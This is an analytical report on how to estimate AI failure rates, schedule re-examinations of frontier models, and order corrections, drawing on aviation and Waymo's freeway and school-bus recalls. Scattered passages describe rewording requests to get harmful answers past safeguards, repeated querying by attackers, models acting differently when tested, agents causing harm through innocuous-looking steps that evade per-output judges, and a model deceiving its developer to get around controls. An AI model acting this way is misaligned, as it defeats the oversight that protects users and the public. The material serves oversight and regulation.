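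The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. The comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, in five urban areas without much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. The total also combines many versions of the software. If the latest version had a new fault, the hundreds of millions of miles driven by earlier versions would hide it for some time.

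### When use changes or somebody attacks

All these methods estimate failures under a particular pattern of use. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a model therefore has no single failure rate. In an evaluation Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. The model would get about 13 percent of a user's questions wrong if nine-tenths were like the first set and the rest like the second, and about 41 percent wrong if those proportions were reversed.

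The chance of a rare failure can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. In one case, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent. A test that included only the original wording would have missed nearly all the risk.

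Some evidence suggests that ordinary changes in use matter less for more common faults. Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error in their GPT-5.4 forecasts and found that changes in users' conversations accounted for a factor of about 2.5 at most. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay and the real service, which engineers can reduce. But Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same when a model gains new tools or abilities, because people will then use it for things that no earlier conversation contains.

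The system also changes. Zhao points out that new model weights, instructions, filters or routing can each invalidate an earlier estimate. Developers often replace a model within months, before it can build up the long service record that, in Downer's account, made airliners reliable. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which would make the measured failure rate misleading.

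Attackers are a bigger problem for these estimates than drift because they try one approach after another and keep whatever works. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. An engineer could reasonably leave such a fault alone if only chance could trigger it, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it at will and tell others how.

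Repetition helps attackers too. If a request gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, somebody who sends it 30,000 times has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's answers, so their forecasts don't show that a system is safe from determined attackers. For attacks, it is more useful to measure how much time and skill a capable team needs to get past the safeguards than to estimate a failure rate per query.

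### Faults that every copy shares

Copies of the same AI model have identical faults, unlike aircraft of the same type, which have different cracks. Kim and colleagues found that language models' errors cluster on particular inputs. They gave three models many versions of simple arithmetic problems, changing the names and numbers. In one problem, 82 percent of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred in versions containing the fraction 2/7.

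Clustering makes the error rate easier to measure. Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer queries when they concentrated on the inputs that caused trouble and corrected for this afterwards. But clustering also makes errors harder to guard against. When they had each model answer every question several times and took a majority vote, this removed random slips and left errors that were more concentrated on the same inputs. A second copy of a model is therefore a poor check on the first, much as a second pump is a poor backup if it fails from the same cause.

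Shared faults can also make failures cluster in time. Suppose a model handles a million queries a day and fails on one in a million on average. If the failures are independent, there will be about one a day, and staff will soon notice them. If one unusual event in the news triggers them all, there could be none for 1,000 days and then 1,000 in a single day. The average rate is the same, but the service would appear free of failures for nearly three years, and then staff and safeguards would have to deal with all of them at once.

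Counting queries or miles therefore overstates the evidence about shared faults. If a software update could introduce a fault into every driverless car at once, each update counts as one trial. Thirty updates without such a fault would only support an upper limit of 1 in 10 on the chance of one per update, however many miles the cars had driven.

### From bad outputs to catastrophes

Most of the studies of language models count bad outputs, but a bad output is usually only the first step towards harm. For example, a dangerous answer may be wrong, or may go to someone who was just curious.

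For the imaginary model that gives one dangerous answer a day, an analyst might guess:

- Dangerous answers: 365 a year
- The person intends serious harm: 1 in 100
- The answer gives that person something they needed: 1 in 50
- The attack succeeds: 1 in 1,000
- Catastrophes: 0.000073 a year, or one in about 14,000 years

If each of the three guesses is ten times too low, the result is one catastrophe in about 14 years. Better sampling can make the first number very precise, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in these guesses. The later steps in the FAA's capacitor example were also uncertain, but its engineers had experience of aircraft fires, while nobody has a record of AI catastrophes.

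An AI system can also be dangerous even when its rate of bad outputs is low. An agent could do great damage through a long series of commands that each look acceptable, and a judge that examines one output at a time would count no failures. To detect that kind of harm, testers have to judge the whole task and its effects, so one trial may take hours and they can run far fewer of them.

The output rate is still useful for comparing versions of a model. If a new version gives ten times as many dangerous answers as the old one on the same test, and nothing else in the chain has changed, the expected number of catastrophes rises about tenfold, even though nobody knows the original number.

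## Setting the interval between examinations of an AI system

A developer who examined an AI model in January cannot assume the result still holds in June, because by then the software around the model and the people using it will probably have changed. The model itself does not wear out. If nobody changes it, it will answer the same questions about as well in ten years as it does today.

### What changes when nothing wears out

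The most obvious change is a new version of the model, which may have abilities and faults that the old one lacked. A developer can also give the same model new tools or permissions. An agent that could only suggest code in January may be running code on the company's servers by March, so a mistake that a programmer would previously have caught takes effect immediately.

Users also learn to get more out of a model. They may split a long task into steps, have several copies check each other's work, or write software that lets the model keep notes. The January examination measured only what the testers could get the model to do with the methods they knew.

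New users and attackers create situations that tests before release could not include. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers put malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. Safeguards can therefore become inadequate even if the model's abilities stay the same.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. If an auditor found an agent safe partly because it could not send email, that finding would expire the day the agent got an email account. This practice takes few resources, and developers could start now.

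### Calendar dates and triggers

A calendar interval is easy to enforce because anyone can see that a report is late, but a developer can finish several models between scheduled examinations. A trigger ties the examination to an event that could change the risk, such as a new model, a new permission, a serious incident or a specified rise in capability. But somebody has to notice the event and admit that it counts, and that person usually works for the developer.

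The first company frameworks combined compute thresholds with time limits. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method). It also called for tests every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, called for tests at every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's, of May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its time limit to six months. Later versions have replaced all of these rules.

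| Document | Date | Fixed schedule | Events that call for new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | February 2026, since amended | A risk report every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | None | Release of a frontier model; a much more capable agent, even for internal use; a major change in how people can use a model |
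| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 | September 2025 | Regular tests, at no stated interval | An exceptional rise in capability |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | An updated report at least every six months on a developer's most capable models; a yearly review of its framework | Reason to think the last report no longer holds |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | A summary of risk assessments on internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule; a yearly review of the framework | Release of a new or substantially modified model |

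Companies revise these documents often, so anyone applying them should look for a later version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two capability thresholds and to the dates each report covers.

Google DeepMind's approach is the closest to aviation's. It sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability, so the tests give warning if a model could reach that level before the next round. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or lower the threshold.

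The fixed schedules do not guarantee regular assessments. SB 53 requires developers to send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, but does not say how often they must make those assessments. A developer can skip the EU's six-monthly update if the model has not changed, although it must still respond to new evidence of danger.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A framework that matched the highest score any company earned on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has broken them. SB 53 allows fines of up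 to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, and a vague framework is harder to violate.

Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include a safety margin because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. This is also a reason not to wait for a visible jump in capability before testing again. OpenAI's framework covers minor updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, but detecting such an increase requires testing the update.

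Tracking computing power is no substitute for testing either. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. An examination trigger based on raw computing power would have missed the change. Effective compute, which also counts improvements in methods, would include it in principle, but only if the developer had estimated those improvements correctly.

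The sensible rule is to examine the system at a calendar limit or when a trigger occurs, whichever comes first. Alaska Airlines had such a rule for its wear checks but dropped the triggers and kept only the calendar limit.

### An illustration with a doubling time

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

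The calculation below is only an illustration, and neither METR nor any developer has proposed it. It treats capability like a growing crack, with an alarm level in place of the detectable size and a danger level in place of the critical size. In this example, a developer believes its agents will become dangerous at a time horizon of 200 hours and sets the alarm two doublings lower, at 50 hours.

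- Detection window: 2 × 3.6 = 7.2 months
- Interval with a safety factor of 3: 7.2 ÷ 3 = 2.4 months
- Growth during a six-month gap: 2^(6 ÷ 3.6) = about 3.2 times

If examinations are six months apart, a model just below the alarm level at one examination could have a successor at nearly 160 hours by the next. The developer would then have about five weeks before its models reached the danger level.

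The interval depends directly on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Detection window | Interval | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 4.7 months | 1.8 times |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 2.4 months | 3.2 times |
| 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 1.2 months | 10 times |

The first row uses the 2019 to 2025 trend from METR (2026), based on its original set of tasks. A developer who set a 4.7-month interval from that trend and never revised it could now be sure of only one examination in the window instead of three.

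The window also has to leave time to act. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level the day after an examination. The next examination begins 2.4 months later, and if it takes a month, the developer has 3.8 months left to strengthen its safeguards. If that work takes six months, the window has to be 9.4 months long, which means lowering the alarm level from 50 hours to about 33.

### Where the comparison with cracks fails

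A crack grows through every length from 2 mm to 20 mm, but the capability of a developer's models rises in steps as each new model finishes training. One model might have a time horizon of 40 hours and the next 220 hours, which would leave no detection window. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its risk assessment. Examining an unchanged model every 2.4 months would reveal little except the effects of new tools and prompting methods. The most important examination is therefore the one before anybody uses a new model, though long training runs may also need examinations partway through.

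"Anybody" has to include the developer's own staff. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and an examination tied to public release would have missed all of them. They also raised the estimate of how fast capability was growing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found a speed-up of 1.7 times with an earlier model, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased ones.

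Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since announced it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop its successors. This leaves a fixed period for examination, though two weeks is short for anything that automated tests can't cover. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring developers to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.

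AI also has no agreed equivalent of the critical crack length that engineers can calculate for a wing fitting, because nobody can calculate the time horizon at which an agent becomes dangerous. The 200 hours used above is an invented figure, and if the true one were 100, the detection window would be half as long. Time horizons on software tasks may also be a poor guide to other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, so the companies' frameworks don't supply a threshold either.

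Even the present level of capability is hard to measure. By January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent whatever the method. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. If models' true time horizons were 2.3 times as long as measured, 4.3 months of the 7.2-month window would already have passed when the alarm sounded.

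The uncertainty can be even greater for individual models. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's estimate for one model ranged from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, which is more than a year of growth at the current rate and nearly twice the width of the window.

The amount of progress in a doubling also varies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. An alarm set two doublings below the danger level could therefore give much more warning on one part of the scale than on another.

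The result also depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46 percent of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That suggests a time horizon of a few hours on real work, compared with 27 hours on METR's tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that forecasts based on the tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do. This objection is strong for ordinary office work but weaker for a task such as breaking into a computer, where an agent can check for itself whether it has succeeded, as it can in many of the tests.

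Better measurement is expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. If models keep improving at the current rate, those tasks would probably be too easy to measure their limits within a year or so.

With this much uncertainty, a safety factor of 3 is probably too small. A developer can lower the alarm threshold, which produces more false alarms, or examine the system more often, which costs more. It can also prepare the stronger safeguards before it needs them, so that less harm results if the alarm comes late.

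### Who examines, and with what access

An outsider who can only send questions to a finished product cannot tell whether the developer has a stronger unreleased model or whether staff follow the safety policy. Brundage and colleagues propose audits based on access to confidential information, including the model's internals, the training process, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They want auditors to examine the whole company because a model can do harm without being released.

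They define four assurance levels by how much an auditor has to take on trust. The first is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. The second gives the auditor more access and relies less on the company's statements, and is their near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

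Their proposal also sets different intervals for different parts of the company. Auditors would closely examine things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, on regular dates. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated checks would continuously monitor settings and model behaviour that can change overnight. This seems better than a single interval for everything, for the same reason that airlines inspect tyres and wing spars on different schedules.

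To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and a separate body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's access to AI companies has grown quickly. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 that relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, where they saw data on training and computing, looked at test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

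METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty. Improvement that used to take 6 months would now take 3, or between 2 and 4.6 across METR's range. An interval set in 2025 needs to be shortened by the same proportion so that models improve no more between examinations than they did before.

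The estimate could be too high because it covers well-specified tasks that a computer can score, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to Anthropic employees' own guesses that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive.

The study also tested one of Anthropic's alarms, a capability threshold set at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In August, the public version of Anthropic's risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private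 report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

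The measurement is too uncertain to distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from the threshold of 2. The FAA avoids this problem by sending a case to its review board when the risk reaches two-thirds of its guideline. A similar rule would have started a review at a speed-up of about 1.3, while there was still time to debate the measurement.

METR could compare the two versions of the report only because Anthropic had given it both. The FAA did not have similar access to Boeing's files when it let airlines wait longer before inspecting the MD-11's engine mounts. But the public cannot check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that this evidence was removed.

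Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason not to publish them, since faster progress elsewhere would shorten everyone's detection window, but it doesn't justify keeping them from a regulator. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to the authorities.

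NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Anthropic has also said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. But Mother Jones points out that the companies still decide how much access evaluators get. An evaluator that could lose access after an unwelcome report is less independent than a bank examiner, even if it takes no money from the companies.

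### Testing safeguards between examinations

A monitor, like a standby pump, can fail unnoticed between examinations. On average, the fault would go undetected for half the interval between tests, which is three months if tests are six-monthly and half a week if they are weekly. Unlike many pumps, a monitor can usually keep working while a developer sends it harmless test cases, so daily tests are practical.

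Unlike pumps, safeguards seldom fail at a constant rate. They are more likely to fail when somebody changes something. A new model may phrase things in ways the old monitor doesn't recognise, or an engineer may exempt one team from a filter and forget to remove the exemption. Developers should therefore repeat the tests after each change, as well as at regular intervals.

A safeguard can also pass all its old tests and fail against a new kind of attack. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its filters, and in February 2026 it set a goal of having an internal method that would find at least as much as all of them combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met this goal in October, based on a comparison with the outsiders' results on its biological weapons filters. This is Anthropic's own assessment and covers one kind of misuse. But an automated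 system can search for weaknesses again after every update, while outsiders need time to find them.

The tests should also include the people who have to respond. At Davis-Besse in 1985, two emergency valves failed to reopen even though they had passed their tests, which had never applied full pressure. A developer could make a similar mistake by checking that a monitor raises an alert but not whether someone reads it at night and has the authority to stop the agent.

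## Ordering corrections to AI systems already in use

Testing before release misses the rarer faults, which users then find. In California, a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can offer rides in driverless cars, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a given fault show only, with 95% confidence, that it occurs less than about once every 17,000 miles. Someone therefore needs the authority to order corrections after approval. Driverless cars are the clearest example for AI because the DMV issues and can restrict their permits.

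### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, attributes these incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

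Waymo restricted its own freeway driving after each set of incidents. In June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, which meant updating their software. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates on 29 June.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV cited the failure of the earlier corrections. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

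Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerned intersections where a police officer directs traffic, and Waymo had finished that update before filing.

### Acting before the investigation ends

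The California DMV must normally give a company 30 days' notice before it restricts a permit, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard". The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running until an investigation is complete. The definition does not require that anyone has been hurt, and Waymo says the November closure incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

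The company can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime, as an immediate NRC order does. To get the restriction lifted, the company has to submit data showing how it has dealt with the fault.

The DMV can also fit the measure to the fault by limiting the number of cars, or the roads, hours or weather in which they drive, or by requiring a safety driver. A company needs a new approval to use a different type of road or to raise its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The rules do not list new software among the changes that need a new approval, even though an update can alter how every car drives.

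Under federal recall rules, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it even if it has already fixed every vehicle. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes a recall that Waymo issued months after correcting software that let cars hit chains and gates. The filing puts the fault and the remedy on public record, so others can check whether the fault comes back. An open federal recall of the driving software also allows the DMV to suspend the affected cars immediately.

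### Why a good average does not settle the matter

Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. The company's strong injury record, covered earlier, comes from surface streets, so it gives little information about freeways. An average could also hide a dangerous fault in one situation.

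The 13 spring incidents and the three on 5 November make 16 entries into closed lanes or construction zones. If none of them injured anybody, the chance of an injury per entry could still be as high as 17 percent. That figure treats the entries as independent, but all the cars ran much the same software and several entered on the same day. It may be fairer to count four dates instead of 16 entries, which raises the limit to 53 percent.

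Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars enters 30 closed sections of freeway a year. In the rest of its freeway driving, it seriously injures one person a year, where human drivers would seriously injure four.

| Chance of serious injury per entry | Injuries a year, driverless | Injuries a year, human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 | 4 |
| 10% | 4 | 4 |
| 17% | 6.1 | 4 |

If the first row is right, a ban moves passengers into more dangerous cars, which is a serious objection to banning anything based on alarming incidents. But 16 entries without an injury cannot rule out the last row.

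The DMV had other reasons to act. Road workers behind the cones don't benefit from the rides and rely on drivers to stay out of the work zone. The fault had returned after a recall, so the company's account of its cause was wrong or incomplete. And the ban did not cover surface streets, where Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. A narrower order, such as requiring a safety driver on freeways, might have protected the workers with less disruption to passengers. Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

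### Reporting duties for frontier models

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. For developers that sign it, the Code of Practice adds deadlines, which run from when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

| Incident | First report due within |
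|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

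California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their own deadlines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with the legislature cut its maximum penalties, which were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties available from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
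| First report | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Agency can seek a model's withdrawal | Yes | No | No |

For a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion and California's would be about $1 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance with EU rules.

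SB 53 does not require developers to report most near misses. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. This counts even if nobody is hurt, provided that it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If California's reporting rules for self-driving cars had covered only injuries, Waymo would not have had to report its cars' drives into construction zones. Reports of faults that have hurt nobody will be as necessary to an AI regulator as they are to an aircraft regulator.

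Developers could help by deciding in advance which events they will report. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) attributes this recommendation to a study of incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation. Staff would then not have to argue about definitions during an emergency, when the company has the most reason to choose a narrow one.

### Applying the airworthiness test to a model

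The Commission has the strongest of these powers. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it itself. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses these requests.

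The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that other products of the same design are likely to share or develop. Copies of an AI model have identical faults, so an unsafe condition in one is nearly always present in the others. One confirmed failure is therefore stronger evidence about the other copies than one cracked fitting is about a fleet of aircraft, and a regulator has less reason to wait for a second failure before ordering a correction.

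Copies of the same model are used in different settings. A model that follows instructions hidden in a document may embarrass a company that uses it to summarise reports, but may ruin one that lets it make payments. A correction order should therefore state which tools, permissions and users make the fault dangerous. Waymo's June recall, for example, covered only vehicles capable of driverless freeway driving.

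Deciding whether the condition is unsafe is harder. An FAA engineer can compare a part's strength with what the design rules require, but nobody has set a comparable standard for how often an AI agent may ignore an instruction. Without one, a developer and a regulator who agree on all the facts of an incident can still disagree about whether the model is unsafe.

Corrections to AI systems can be quick. Waymo updated its whole affected fleet in two weeks, while airlines had six years to replace the 737's rudder controls. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch every user to a new version within hours, or back to the old one if the correction causes problems. But if a company has published the model's weights, an order to withdraw the model will not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

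### Whether retraining can end the need for inspection

A developer that has retrained a model to stop a dangerous behaviour might ask the regulator to accept the retraining as a terminating action and require no further inspections.

Waymo's experience is a reason for caution. In some circumstances its cars stopped for school buses and then set off again while the buses' red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025, but did not say in its filings whether the updates involved retraining. That month, a federal official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as Austin's school district had requested after 19 incidents (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

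A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

The freeway correction also appeared to work for about 19 weeks, from Waymo's return to freeways in June until the Burlingame incident. This was weak evidence that the correction had changed anything, because the cars had previously driven on freeways for about five months before the first incident in Waymo's recall filing.

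Retraining can improve an AI system's performance on a test without correcting its behaviour more broadly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. A regulator who saw only the test score would have approved a remedy that did little elsewhere.

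Broader training generalised better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. These results are encouraging because the training differed from the test, but they come from experiments on older models, and a score near zero on a test of limited size does not rule out rare failures.

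Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are consistent if the breadth of the training matters, but a regulator cannot yet tell from the training alone how broadly a correction will change a system's behaviour.

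The regulator can ask for better evidence. Suppose an agent took a forbidden shortcut in 1 of every 200 tasks before retraining. By the rule of three:

- 600 clean tasks afterwards support a rate below 1 in 200, which is barely enough to show any improvement.
- 6,000 clean tasks support a rate below 1 in 2,000, a tenfold improvement.

Someone outside the team that retrained the system should choose the test tasks, which should differ from the training examples in wording, setting and tools. Even if the system passes, retraining is best treated as an interim measure, and the tests should be repeated after each later update, because further training can undo the correction.

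Removing a permission comes closer to a terminating action. An agent with no means of sending email cannot leak a file by email, whatever it has learned, and an inspector can check that the permission is still off. But the owner loses whatever the permission was useful for, just as Waymo's passengers lost the faster route.

### Proposals for stronger powers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the US government to have powers that neither state law provides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could also block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

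The power to block training runs would let a regulator act before a fault exists in thousands of copies, but on weaker evidence. A DMV official can watch a video of a car driving through cones, while an official who blocks a training run has to rely on a forecast. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a wait of 60 to 90 days is about half to four-fifths of the doubling time. That is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has set itself, but still short for correcting a serious fault and testing the result.

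David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The phrase usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to benefit itself, for instance through rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This is a fair worry about outside testing and resident evaluators, which could cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Legislators can reduce it by exempting smaller developers, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties. The charge applies less to the compulsory wait, which would mostly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's own.

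Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Those on domestic safety often cite the NRC and the FAA as possible examples to follow, and several call for a single outside body with a clear mandate. But most recommend adapting these examples rather than copying them, because AI systems are opaque, their safety goals can be ambiguous, and private companies hold much of the sensitive information. One suggestion is to have private auditors check governance and security under public supervision, while a public body runs the most safety-critical model tests.

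*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes disagreement over how closely to follow such industries. Some writers think existing controls need only minor changes. Others have found that aviation's methods of hazard analysis reveal problems in machine learning but are workable only with continuous monitoring after release. Kierans and colleagues side with a third group, who would match each legal tool to the kind of harm it handles best. They also cite research on Japan before the Fukushima accident, which describes formal compliance alongside "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A new AI agency could have the same powers as the NRC and still fail in this way.

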